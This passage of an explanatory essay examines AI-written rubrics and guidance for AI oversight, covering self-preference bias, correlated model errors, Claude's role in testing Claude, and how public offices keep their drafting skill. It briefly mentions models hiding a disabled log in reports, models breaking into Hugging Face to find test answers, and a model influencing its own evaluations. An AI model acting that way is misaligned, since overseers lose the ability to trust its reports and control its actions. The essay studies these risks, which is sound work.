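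On average, models ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, and the bias appeared both with and without a rubric. Revealing which model wrote each answer slightly reduced the bias, so hiding the names is not a solution.

This comparison can't show which models were right, because the other seven could have underrated an answer. Pombal, Rei and Martins avoided this problem in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) by using criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas. Some judges were more than 50 per cent more likely to pass an answer that failed a criterion if they had written it themselves. On programming tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failed answers as those of unrelated models, although only 3 per cent of its verdicts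 were wrong overall.

On HealthBench, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, which could easily reorder the leading models. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was an exception, scoring its own answers there less leniently than other models'. Taking a majority vote among several judges reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it.

Both of these experiments tested judges that apply criteria rather than models that write them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) came closer by having models write the test material too, mainly for translation. Each test favoured the model that wrote it. Writing the test and judging the results each introduced bias, and doing both introduced more. Every model ranked itself first, contrary to the consensus of the others.

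A model that writes a rubric could introduce a similar bias by leaving things out. The same training shapes both its reports and its criteria for good reports, so a model that wouldn't mention the disabled log in a report may not write a rubric that requires mentioning it either. This is an inference, because none of these researchers counted how often a model's rubric omits the model's own typical faults.

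### Would a second model notice the gap?

The company could ask another developer's model to write or check the rubric. This should reduce self-preference, but different models often make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), 15 models with publicly available weights judged whether claims were true, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.25. The tasks and measures differ, so neither figure directly measures how often two models would omit the same criterion.

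Even a weak correlation between models' omissions would matter. If each of two models overlooks 20 per cent of the criteria that a rubric needs, and their omissions are independent, both will overlook 4 per cent of the criteria. With a correlation of 0.25, that share doubles to 8 per cent (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.2 × 0.8). With a correlation of 0.77, it rises to 16 per cent, so adding the second model barely helps.

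Choosing a better model may not solve this. Better models make fewer mistakes, but other good models may be less likely to catch the ones that remain. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

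Changing how a model searches may help more than changing the model. Karkehabadi and colleagues' longer method sent GPT-5.6 Sol through the documents several times, looking first at contract clauses, then at names that appeared in several documents, then at stated facts. On two tasks, this method covered 89.5 per cent of the experts' criteria, while a single request to the same model covered 82.9 per cent. Together they covered 93.4 per cent, because each found criteria the other missed.

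### What Anthropic says about using Claude to test Claude

Anthropic staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse results and fix problems under time pressure, according to the system card the company published with the model in February 2026. The company acknowledges that a misaligned model, one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the systems that measure its capabilities.

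Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It thought its training methods were unlikely to produce a model with dangerous, coherent goals of its own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in this one. The second reason is somewhat circular, because the evidence would have come partly from evaluations run on systems the model had helped to fix. The company also warns that, as models improve and deadlines stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand. This is close to the erosion claim, but Anthropic presents it as a future risk, not something it has observed.

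The system card does not say that Opus 4.6 wrote the standards for its own release or decided whether it met them. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees its safety policy, made the final decision after an internal team criticised the findings. Human judgement mattered a great deal because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the benchmark scores Anthropic had used to rule out a higher level of risk. The company relied on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could fully replace a junior researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that the company's conclusion rested primarily on this survey.

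Sixteen employees are a small panel and hardly an independent one. But when the tests stop being informative, a company has little to rely on besides its employees' judgment, so it matters more that they can still assess a model for themselves.

Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Claude Opus 4.6* that the analyst Peter Wildeford objected to how much of the evaluation Claude models did. A forum post, *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, calls Anthropic more transparent than any other leading AI company but argues that the company acknowledged the circularity without resolving it. Other companies may well use their models in the same way and say less about it.

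Claude models have also helped to write and review documents that govern them. In the acknowledgements of the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic credits several Claude models with commenting on drafts and, in some cases, writing first-draft text. It names people as the main authors and does not identify the passages that began as a model's draft. For Claude Opus 4.7, released in April, Anthropic had another of its models review the report on the new model's alignment. It published the reviewer's comment that the evaluation had taken place under real pressure of time and left some things unexplained. That criticism shows that the review was not a formality, but the reviewer may still share blind spots with the model under review.

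### Checking AI-written criteria against people's grades

The best reply to these concerns is that people can control criteria they didn't write by grading some outputs themselves and checking whether the AI-written rubric gives the same results.

The company with the coding assistant could take 100 reports and have experienced engineers accept or reject each one before they see the rubric. It could then score the same reports with the rubric, counting 0.8 or more as acceptable. Suppose the results are as follows:

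| | Engineers accept | Engineers reject |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric accepts | 70 | 12 |
| Rubric rejects | 4 | 14 |

The rubric's verdicts match the engineers' on 84 of the 100 reports, but about 65 would match by chance because both accept most reports. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is 0.54 ((84 − 65.4) ÷ (100 − 65.4)), which is moderate.

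The 12 reports that only the rubric accepted are the most useful. If the engineers rejected five of them for hiding a disabled log, the company has found a criterion that the rubric lacks. It can add that criterion and test the new rubric on fresh reports, since any rubric will look good on the cases that people used to fix it. The survey describes a 2025 experiment by Harada and colleagues that revised rubrics wherever their scores differed from people's. Even a minimal rubric ended up matching rubrics that people had written by hand. This is good evidence that people can grade cases and leave the wording to AI.

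In *R2-Write* (2026), a project on training models to write, three experts checked AI judges' evaluations of 100 pieces of writing and agreed with 90.3 per cent of them. But the experts saw the scores and reasons first, so they may have accepted some judgements they would not have reached alone. Agreement with a score also doesn't show that the list of criteria is complete. For *C2* (2026), researchers inspected the criteria directly. They read 80 rubrics from each of two models, without knowing which model had written them, and recorded missing, irrelevant, contradictory and ambiguous criteria. About a third of the weaker model's rubrics were too vague to use properly.

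People's grades also leave things out. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes a system that learns grading criteria from people's preferences between answers. Of its 159 criteria for code, 118 concern formatting, because people's preferences often depended on how the code looked rather than whether it worked. A rubric that matched those preferences perfectly would still be a poor guide to good code.

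The check is weakest for criteria that nobody has thought of. An engineer who reads a neat report that doesn't mention the log has no reason to suspect anything is missing, unless they also look at the machine's records. They accept the report, and it also passes the rubric. The company counts this as agreement, which makes the rubric look more reliable.

Rare faults may not appear in the sample. If one report in 200 conceals a disabled log, a sample of 100 has a 61 per cent chance of containing none. Because the rubric doesn't penalise the fault, training can then make it more common, so a check made before training may no longer hold. The company would need people to keep grading new outputs and to revise their criteria when they see something unexpected, as the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study did.

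Some new criteria will be recognized as necessary only after events outside the sample. Before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a rubric for hacking tests might well have lacked a criterion against attacking an outside company to find the answers. If no earlier model had tried this, comparing the rubric with people's grades would not have revealed the gap.

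## Can AI drafting strengthen oversight instead?

Many offices have never had enough staff to draft every definition carefully. Without AI, a state office with three employees might borrow its guidance on critical safety incidents from a developer's lawyers, or publish none at all. An AI draft that two officials check could be better than either, even if the officials would have learned more by writing it themselves.

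Optimists argue that AI gives small institutions expertise they could never afford, and gives legislators a source of text other than lobbyists. They also argue that it frees staff from routine writing, which leaves them more time to deliberate, and that it can produce objections and rival drafts that improve people's own judgement. If all this is right, an office that delegates its first drafts to AI may oversee AI better than it did before.

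### Expertise that small offices never had

Pahlka (2024), a senior fellow at the American think tank Niskanen Center, argues that responsible use of AI in government will depend far more on competence and capacity than on rules. Pahlka worries that cautious rules will widen the gap between what governments and private companies can do. This gap matters for oversight because developers can use AI to write incident reports and legal arguments, which an office that avoided AI would have to answer by hand. But if competence matters most, an office without competent staff will not use AI well.

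*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at the Central Bank of Ireland that tested whether AI can help officials in a field they don't know. The researchers randomly gave an AI tool to some of the 143 staff who took part. The bank also regulates insurers, and one task, which assumed no background in insurance, was to answer questions about an insurer's report on its finances and risks. Staff with AI scored 2.21 out of 4 on average, against 1.89 for the others, and took 33 minutes instead of 50. Those who had scored lowest on an earlier test without AI gained the most.

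Part of this advantage may come from longer answers. The graders gave few points for one-word answers, and on two questions a quarter or more of the staff without AI wrote little more than "yes" or "no". Staff with AI did worse than staff without it on questions that required combining information from across the document. In a separate data-analysis task, they scored 32.3 out of 40, against 36.5 for staff without AI. The tool ran on GPT-4o, which current models far surpass, so these weaknesses have probably shrunk. But Fitzpatrick and colleagues did not retest staff with the AI taken away, so the trial can't show whether they learned anything about insurance.

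A larger randomised trial found no clear benefit. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied a tool that answers questions using more than 4,000 World Bank reports. They invited 2,212 people, mostly in policy and development work, to use it and kept 552 on a waiting list. The invited group reported saving no more time and finishing no more major pieces of work than the waiting list. However, 80 per cent of those without access had used another AI service in the previous week, so the trial largely compared one AI tool with others. Only 11 per cent of the invited group and 22 per cent of the waiting list completed the final survey, which could also have distorted the result.

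AVA's design may matter more for oversight than the time it saves. It declines to answer when the reports in its library don't support an answer, and it declined 40 to 70 per cent of questions when the library held only about 50 reports. It also links its claims to pages in the reports, so a small office could check its answers without already being expert in the subject. The office could not check a definition of "deceptive techniques" this way, because no report settles what the term should mean.

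Better documents also don't prove that an office has gained expertise. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) covers many randomised trials and concludes that AI reliably speeds up writing. But it suggests that in simple writing tasks, weaker writers may catch up with stronger ones largely because people submit the AI's text with little or no change. Officials who did this would publish better guidance without becoming more able to defend it when a developer challenged it.

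### From lobbyists to model suppliers

State legislators with few staff already copy bills from outside groups, and lobbyists draft text for members of Congress free of charge. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, argue that AI could provide similar help, and that a single AI tool might do as much for a legislator's office as several extra employees, at far lower cost.

They also expect AI to shift power from the executive to the legislature, because legislators who can manage more detail can leave agencies less to decide. They cite research on laws that Congress enacted between 1993 and 2014, which measured complexity by how precisely a law set out which agencies and officials would share power over a policy. Major laws passed under divided government, when no single party controlled both Congress and the White House, were 65 per cent more complex than similar laws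 passed under unified government. Sanders and Schneier infer that legislators who disagree with a president write the details themselves. Legislators gained another reason to do so in 2024, when the Supreme Court ended the Chevron doctrine, under which courts had deferred to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws.

This research explains why legislators want complex laws, but it covers a period before they could use language models, so it can't show that AI will help them write good ones. If SB 53 had defined "deceptive techniques" in detail, California's officials would have had less to interpret. But somebody would still have had to choose between the possible meanings, and a busy legislator might have left that choice to the AI. A detailed definition in a statute is also harder to change when models start to fail in new ways.

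Using AI for checking is easier to defend. Sanders and Schneier give the example of an insurance bill that repeats a list of disasters many times but in one place omits a disaster. An AI reviewer can catch such mistakes, which can have serious consequences. The two note that in 2015 a mistake in four words of the Affordable Care Act put the health coverage of more than 7 million Americans at risk.

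Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that technology companies might manipulate AI-written laws, just as lobbyists steer policy to benefit their clients. How much this matters depends on what the law covers. A company that sells language models has little to gain from the wording of a bill on harvesting machinery, though a farm lobbyist may have a lot to gain. But the company has an obvious interest in how a regulator defines a critical safety incident.

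These sources contain no evidence that a developer has slanted its model's legal drafting. But officials might not notice if one did, since few people in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment realised that their writing assistant was biased. By contrast, legislators can usually find out who a lobbyist works for and discount the advice accordingly.

Dependence on a supplier also carries commercial and political risks. In Bowie (2026), *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, Jack Perschke, who founded the company Great Wave AI, asks what would happen to British departments if a large American supplier raised its prices or geopolitics changed. He proposes shared software that would let departments swap one model for another. A senior official who spoke under a pseudonym would go further and follow France, which has a national AI system for its public sector. Either approach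 would protect an office against a price rise but wouldn't help much if all the available models interpreted "deceptive techniques" too narrowly.

### Where the saved time goes

A fellow working at 10 Downing Street said that Redbox, an AI tool for British officials, could summarise 50 documents in seconds, according to Civil Service World's *Why the policy profession must embrace AI*. The same work used to take a full day. Whether this strengthens oversight depends on how officials use the time saved and whether they needed to read the documents themselves.

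The British government's trials of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant for office software, provide some evidence that AI can free up staff time. The saving of 26 minutes a day that the Social Europe essay cites comes from the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), in which 20,000 staff in 12 government organisations were given Copilot for three months. Towards the end, 7,115 users answered a survey in which they chose a range for the time they saved each day, and the researchers averaged the midpoints to get the 26 minutes. More than 70 per cent agreed that Copilot cut the time they spent on searching and mundane tasks and gave them more time for strategic work. However, the trial had no comparison group, and policy teams had trouble when the work required nuance or their sources disagreed, both of which are common in policy work.

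The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) used a better design, comparing survey answers from 1,716 Copilot users with those of 2,535 colleagues who didn't have it and adjusting for differences such as their jobs and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. Users said they put the time into work such as project delivery and strategic planning. But licences went to volunteers and people nominated by colleagues, nobody measured how long tasks took before the trial, and users may have overstated how productively they used the time they saved.

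A third evaluation, the Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), tried to count the extra work that AI creates. Staff recorded each use of Copilot in a diary, and the evaluators counted the time as lost if staff discarded the output or did the task only because they had Copilot. Copilot still saved a little time on most kinds of task, but the evaluators found no evidence of higher productivity, and colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any. Only about 32 per cent of participants returned a diary. The department also found that staff checked Copilot's output inconsistently, so some of the saving may have come from skipped checks.

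Savings across the whole civil service look smaller. Bowie reports that only about 26 per cent of civil servants say AI saves them more than an hour a week, whereas 26 minutes a day would be over two hours a week. The figures are not directly comparable, because many civil servants do jobs where AI can save little time, such as interviewing benefit claimants.

Saving even 26 minutes a day per person would give an office of five almost 11 extra hours a week. Staff could use that time to work through a complicated incident together, but a manager with a target for published documents may prefer that they publish more guidance. None of the three evaluations measured whether officials considered more options or reached better decisions, so the claim that saved time goes into deliberation rests on what users say.

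*Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence*, from the British think tank the Institute for Government, argues that officials could use the time AI saves them to visit front-line services and learn things that nobody has written down. It also argues that AI makes expertise more important, because somebody has to correct its drafts, but harder to acquire, because officials have traditionally learned by gathering and summarising evidence. The fellow who no longer spends a day reading 50 documents, for example, knows less about what they contain, despite having more time to think about them.

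The same trade-off arises with Consult, a British government tool that sorts responses to public consultations. According to the Institute for Government, the government says Consult works a thousand times faster than human analysts. The Incubator for AI, the government team piloting it, claims that automation could save most of the £80 million spent on this analysis. The Joseph Rowntree Foundation's *Harder better faster stronger* accepts that the tool would save thousands of hours, but warns that officials could miss the one story that would have changed their minds, and would lose the cumulative effect of reading what people wrote. It also acknowledges that officials rarely have much freedom to act on such stories.

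Faster sorting may not leave officials much spare time in the long run because, as Bowie notes, campaigners can also use AI to generate responses in bulk. If they do, officials will have more submissions to sort and less reason to trust them.

### Four ways to read 63 documents

AI can move people's effort from finding material to interpreting it. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis*, Turobov and Coyle (2026) compared four ways of finding the main themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI. Analysts normally label important passages with short codes, then group the codes into themes.

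| Method | What it produced | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Five experts read the texts | The deepest analysis, including assumptions that the texts left unstated | All of the work |
| A custom version of ChatGPT followed a written protocol | 713 codes, each with a quotation | Checked the output and built 12 themes |
| A script sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations, and 57 overlapping themes | Set the criteria for reducing 57 themes to nine, and checked the result |
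| A statistical model grouped words that occur together | 14 rough topics without quotations | Very little |

Turobov and Coyle thought the custom ChatGPT best balanced depth and breadth, because people spent their time on interpretation and could check each code against a quotation. They recommend it as the normal method for government analysts. But the experts' analysis set the standard for depth, so the comparison could not show whether a model's analysis was better than theirs on any point.

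The script's results are the most relevant to who controls a definition. Somebody had to set the criteria for which of the 57 themes were really the same, even though the script looked fully automatic. Turobov and Coyle write, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist." If an analyst merged "models that hide their actions" into "cybersecurity", a minister might never learn that the documents discussed concealment. Turobov and Coyle expect this problem to remain even with better models, because a model's ability doesn't determine who should answer for the themes in a briefing.

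### Objections and rival drafts

Laura Gilbert, former director of the Incubator for AI, thinks most bad policies fail because nobody asked the questions that would have exposed their flaws. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes policies that four men from the same school produced overnight in Downing Street over pizza and beer. Sometimes a minister's plan rests on a misunderstanding, and nobody present has the standing or incentive to correct it.

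Gilbert's main example is a £3.7 billion reform of probation that the Ministry of Justice launched in 2014. The ministry hired 21 private companies to supervise low- and medium-risk offenders and based part of their pay on whether those people reoffended. But reoffending data takes two years to arrive, and nobody can attribute it to a particular company. The number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million.

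An AI system could easily have flagged the question of how the ministry planned to measure results. Yorkshire Universities' *Four potential positive uses of AI for government policymaking* (2025) recommends using language models this way, to challenge a policy while officials are developing it. A junior official might also find it easier to show a minister an AI-generated objection than to raise the same one personally.

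But probation staff did object to the reform, and the ministry went ahead anyway. AI can't make a minister answer a question, even if it suggests one that nobody has thought of. It might have helped more with Gilbert's other example, a 2022 order that prison staff stop calling prisoners "residents". Gilbert suspects that the people who issued it had not read the six decades of research on how labels affect offenders. A model could have summarised that research, including its mixed findings, in minutes.

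Peer review offers some evidence on whether AI criticism helps people find errors. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a pilot at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, in which AI systems reviewed papers alongside people. Participants said the AI reviews caught technical mistakes that human reviewers had missed. But they complained that the AI reviews were long, dwelt on trivial points and sometimes misread the papers, which made more work for everyone. An official in the state office might likewise have to read 30 objections to a draft to find the one about stolen weights.

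People can benefit from an AI's second opinion even if they miss many of its errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI's judgements of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the judgements, and could then revise their own ratings. They caught only 44 per cent of the errors. But where the AI was wrong, they changed about 21 per cent of their ratings, and only 17 per cent of those changes were in the wrong direction, so the AI's errors worsened less than 4 per cent of these ratings. Where the AI was right, it led them to improve 16 per cent of their ratings. The errors may have done so little harm because the experts had their own ratings to compare with the AI's.

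Starting from an AI's criticism instead may narrow what people think about. In a small test, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) gave four people the same AI-written critique of a conference paper. They rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The critique may have helped them agree on the paper's real merits, or it may have drawn their attention to the same few issues. A test with one paper and four people can't show which. If the critique did narrow their attention, an office using AI criticism this way could miss a problem that a dissenting colleague would otherwise have spotted.

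Objections also need to be specific enough for people to argue with. An official can dispute the claim that a definition omits log-tampering, but can do very little with a score of six out of ten. The British charity Nesta has developed Policy Atlas, an AI tool for finding and summarising evidence. *What are the most impactful use cases for AI in policymaking?* (Policy Atlas and Kanders, 2026) reports that 40 users at the Department of Health and Social Care have taken part in its pilots. An early version gave a single score for the strength of the evidence. *Five lessons from building evidence-strength scoring into an AI policy tool* (Policy Atlas) reports that users could not always tell how the tool had reached this score, so the developers separated the type of evidence from it.

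There is less evidence on rival drafts. In the *Confirmation bias* experiment, seeing arguments for both possible answers made people defer less to a language model, but it did not make them more accurate than the model. Officials given three drafts that define "deceptive techniques" differently would see that they have a choice to make. But if the drafts came from similar models, all three might define the term as false statements, and the officials could take this agreement as confirmation that the definition is right.

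### When both accounts could be true

People who do better work with AI can end up better or worse at working without it. The law students and essay writers who had used AI did better afterwards on some unaided tasks, while the programmers who had used it learned less. For many tasks, such as a city manager formatting a resolution, losing the ability to work unaided hardly matters because the AI will still be available and its mistakes are easy to see.

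Unaided judgement matters more if a supplier might withdraw its model, or if other models would make the same mistake. It matters most when officials are judging AI itself. If the office's staff can assess whether a model deceived its developer only by asking a second model, their approval adds almost nothing to that second model's answer.

AI drafting could also strengthen oversight in some institutions and weaken it in others. Suppose that 40 of the 50 American states have weak offices that reject 20 per cent of bad definitions, and AI help raises this to 40 per cent. The other ten have expert offices, whose rate falls from 80 to 60 per cent as their staff stop drafting. The average across all 50 rises from 32 to 44 per cent, but the decline in the ten expert offices may matter more than their number suggests. California and New York use the same definition of a critical safety incident,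 and if other states copy it, a mistake that an expert office misses could spread to all of them.

Whether AI drafting strengthens oversight may depend on the task, even within a single office. It is likely to help when staff can check the AI's work against something else, such as a quotation, a statute or their own earlier decision. For example, AI could help them compare a developer's report with hundreds of past ones, which three people could not do by hand. AI is more likely to weaken oversight when its draft contains a choice that nobody in the office has considered. The Institute for Government warns that a first draft can put some political principles ahead of others, and that an official who fails to notice will give the minister worse advice.

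Both accounts could be true of the same office at different times. Oversight might improve while experienced drafters were still there to check the AI's work, then decline as they left. The Copilot trials lasted three to six months, so they could show the early improvement but were far too short to show the later decline.

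## Which drafting should people keep, and how can an institution check that it can still judge?

An office that wants the early benefits of AI drafting without the later decline must decide which work its staff will keep, preferably while it still employs people who can do it. Governments have faced similar decisions about contractors for decades. American procurement rules mainly protect officials' authority to decide, while Britain's nuclear regulator wants companies' staff to understand what they buy. Some recent proposals for AI go further and would have people keep doing part of the work themselves.

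### Functions that only officials may perform

In US law, an inherently governmental function is work so closely related to the public interest that only government employees may do it, such as commanding troops or awarding federal contracts. In 2011, the Office of Federal Procurement Policy (OFPP) published Policy Letter 11-01 to clarify which work counts, after a presidential memorandum stated that the line had become blurred.

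Under the letter's main test, which concerns discretion, a function is inherently governmental if whoever performs it can commit the government to one course of action when others are open, unless existing policy already limits the choice and officials oversee it. A contractor may therefore develop options or carry out a decision. But the letter also warns that a contractor's work can be so close to a finished product that it pre-empts the official's decision. An AI-written definition of "deceptive techniques" that an official only has to sign fits that description well.

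The letter also covers critical functions, which an agency needs to carry out its mission and stay in control of it. Contractors may perform these functions, but the agency must employ enough people with the expertise to understand its needs, work out alternatives and keep operating if the contractor fails. This staffing requirement comes closer to protecting oversight capacity, because an agency could make every final decision itself and still have nobody who understood the alternatives.

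Contracting officers find the working rules in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which the government is rewriting. Nearly all federal agencies have adopted the new version's model text, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). In June 2026 the council responsible for the regulation proposed moving the passage on inherently governmental functions from the part on planning purchases to the part on services. The rewrite was still under way on October 1, according to Federal News Network's *In 'unusual arrangement,' Rhodes continues to drive FAR overhaul* (2026).

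The model text, published as *FAR Overhaul*, reserves "determining agency policy" for officials, such as deciding how regulations apply. The older wording also mentioned deciding the content of regulations. Officials presumably still have to do this, since the list of reserved work is not exhaustive. A separate list includes helping to develop regulations and preparing options for a policy. Contractors may normally do the work on that list, but it can become inherently governmental depending on how they and the agency handle it. The agency must determine in writing that a contract includes no inherently governmental work, paying particular attention to how far the contractor's work would restrict officials' discretion or accountability.

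The American rule therefore reserves deciding for officials much more than it reserves drafting. The exception is that only officials may draft testimony to Congress, replies to its letters and responses to auditors, presumably because an agency has to account for itself in those documents. The state office could copy this exception. Its staff should be able to write their own answer to a legislator who asks why the Hugging Face break-in didn't count as a critical safety incident.

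The federal rule doesn't bind a state office, and it covers only contracts for services, which may not include an official's use of licensed software. But the office could easily adopt the rule's written determination. Before using AI on a piece of guidance, staff would list the choices that remain open and name the person who will make each one. This would take perhaps half an hour, but it would become a formality once staff started pasting in the same list every time.

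### The intelligent customer

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) focuses more on what staff know. A nuclear site's operator may hire contractors for work that affects safety, but it must remain an "intelligent customer", able to specify, understand and supervise that work, and to accept or refuse it. ONR's *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024) sets out how inspectors should assess this.

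For example, contractors may prepare a safety case, which sets out the argument and evidence that a plant is safe. The operator's staff must be able to check that the contractor used a suitable method and the right data and assumptions. They must also understand the limits of the analysis, challenge it, and take the lead in presenting its arguments to the regulator. But they don't need to know enough to do the detailed analysis themselves.

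That position counts against a strict version of the erosion claim, since a regulator in a very dangerous industry accepts that people can judge work they couldn't do. But it is an experienced regulator's opinion, not an experimental result. People who can challenge a safety analysis have often done similar work earlier in their careers, and operators can hire such people only while somebody still trains them.

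Inspectors first check whether the operator has a policy on which work to buy and which to keep, named posts for overseeing contractors, and a contingency plan wherever only one person holds a vital skill. They then pick particular jobs and ask the operator how it knew that it needed outside help, where the specification came from, why it chose that contractor, and how it judged the quality of the result.

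An inspector visiting the state office could pick one published definition and ask much the same questions. Staff would have to explain why they used AI for it, where their instructions to the model came from, what they would have counted as a bad draft, and why they accepted this draft. They would fail if they could say only that it read well.

ONR also limits what counts as an operator's own expertise. Before construction of a new plant begins, the company that designed it may hold much of the knowledge about the design. ONR tells inspectors to treat this company as an outside resource and never as part of the operator's core capability, even if it will have a lasting role. By the same reasoning, the state office couldn't count a language model, or a second model that checks the first, as part of its own expertise.

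Under the guide, an established operator that has come to use more contractors without a coherent policy must justify its approach with evidence. Many institutions will be in this position with AI, because staff start using it one task at a time, as Kingsland's city manager did.

ONR says that decisions about contractors contributed directly to several accidents and near misses, including the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield oil depot and the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster. These cases explain ONR's concern but don't show that intelligent-customer rules prevent accidents. Inspectors also depend heavily on explanations and records, which an operator can prepare in advance. And an operator has an outside regulator, whereas a state AI office may not. A legislature's auditors could inspect it, or two states' offices could inspect each other.

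### Proposals for AI

Congress gives agencies power over subjects that the agencies understand better than legislators and judges do, and an agency can drift from the purpose Congress set for it. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, suggests applying American administrative law's solutions to this problem when people delegate the governance of AI to AI systems.

Congress has to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially explicit about major questions. Caputo suggests that people should likewise delegate to AI for specific, limited purposes, and might largely keep some matters, such as critical risk thresholds. An AI system could research and propose a threshold under clear guidance, but an accountable person might still have to accept or reject it. In the state office, a model could suggest how much extra risk counts as "materially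 increased" if staff had first decided what the threshold should achieve.

Agencies must also let the public comment on proposed rules and give their true reasons for a decision, not justifications they make up afterwards. Caputo would apply both requirements to AI. Public comment is easy to apply, but true reasons are harder to get because a model's stated reasons for a clause may not be the real ones. Caputo hopes that examining a model's internal workings or monitoring its written reasoning will help. Meanwhile, officials could write down their own reasons for a definition before they see any draft.

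The comparison with courts complicates the erosion claim. Judges review air pollution rules they could never have written, partly by checking whether the agency considered the evidence and explained its decision. An office might oversee AI drafts in the same way without being good at drafting. But judges hear from opposing parties, whose experts point out what the agency overlooked. Three officials reading a draft have no such help unless they publish it for comment. Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and acknowledges that administrative law often doesn't fit the problems of AI governance.

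Under M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, assess its effects, monitor it and train the people who oversee it. AI counts as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. A system that recommends whether to grant someone benefits could easily qualify. It is less clear that a chatbot drafting a definition would, even if officials later used that definition to decide thousands of cases.

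In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) set out five principles for using these models in policymaking: control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency. They worry that policymakers and their institutions may become worse at analysis and drafting, so control includes remaining able to do the work without the model. They also want a named person to answer for each decision a model contributes to, and fuller disclosure when AI affects a policy's substance and not only its wording.

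The CRAFT principles include no way to measure whether an institution can still work without the model, so a ministry could adopt them without knowing whether it complied. Fourie and colleagues disclose that they used a language model to help collect and synthesise sources, criticise parts of the document and write the first draft of the table summarising the principles. They say that the argument and expertise are their own and that they verified every factual claim. The disclosure follows their own rule, but the table also illustrates how hard it is to separate wording from substance. Drafting it meant deciding how to reduce each principle to a sentence, and many readers will use only the table.

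In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) suggest giving people some tasks purely to keep up their skills, even if AI could do the tasks more efficiently. They also list features of a task that matter when delegating it, such as how easily someone can verify the result, whether its effects are reversible, and how far success is a matter of preference.

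Managers normally give people the tasks they do better than the machine, but here people would get the tasks that teach them most. In the state office, that means defining terms rather than numbering subsections. Each official might take one definition a year from the first awkward case to the published text, chosen by lottery so that nobody can pick an easy one. Newer staff should probably do more, since the evidence that AI stops people from acquiring skills is better than the evidence that experienced people lose them. But no one has established how much practice is enough.

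### Sorting the work on one definition

Most of these rules and proposals distinguish making a choice from carrying it out. They suggest roughly this division for the office's guidance on critical safety incidents.

| Task | Who should do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choose what the incident reports are for | People | Warning other companies and investigating harm are different public purposes, and no document settles which matters more |
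| Find past incidents and other governments' rules | AI | Staff can check each item against its source |
| Rule on awkward incidents | People | Staff find out what they want the definition to do |
| List possible readings of "deceptive techniques" | Shared, with people going first | AI may add readings that staff missed, but seeing its list first could narrow theirs |
| Choose a reading and record the reasons | People | The choice decides future cases, and staff will have to defend it |
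| Turn the decision into guidance | AI | Staff already know what the text should contain |
| Look for cases that the draft handles badly | Shared | People and AI may overlook different cases |
| Check deadlines, cross-references and defined terms | AI | Anyone can verify the result against the statute |

Somebody still has to check the work assigned to AI. An AI search for past incidents can miss some, so staff could check whether it finds several they already know about. They could also test the finished guidance by applying it to the awkward incidents without looking at their earlier rulings. If they had ruled that the visa applications shouldn't count but the guidance covers them, the AI changed the decision while writing it up.

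The third row is the most debatable. A capable model may well rule on incidents more consistently than three busy officials, and the office could compare the model's rulings with theirs afterwards. People should still rule first, mainly because they learn from it, even if they are no more accurate.

How to divide the drafting between people and AI also depends on the document. If the guidance only had to define "business day", AI could do nearly all the work and nobody would lose a useful skill. But a definition that looks harmless can become important. Tomašev and colleagues class drafting an email as reversible, and a draft definition is just as easy to delete. Once the office publishes it, though, developers build their reporting systems around it, and incidents that go unreported under it may never come to light.

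### Who should write first?

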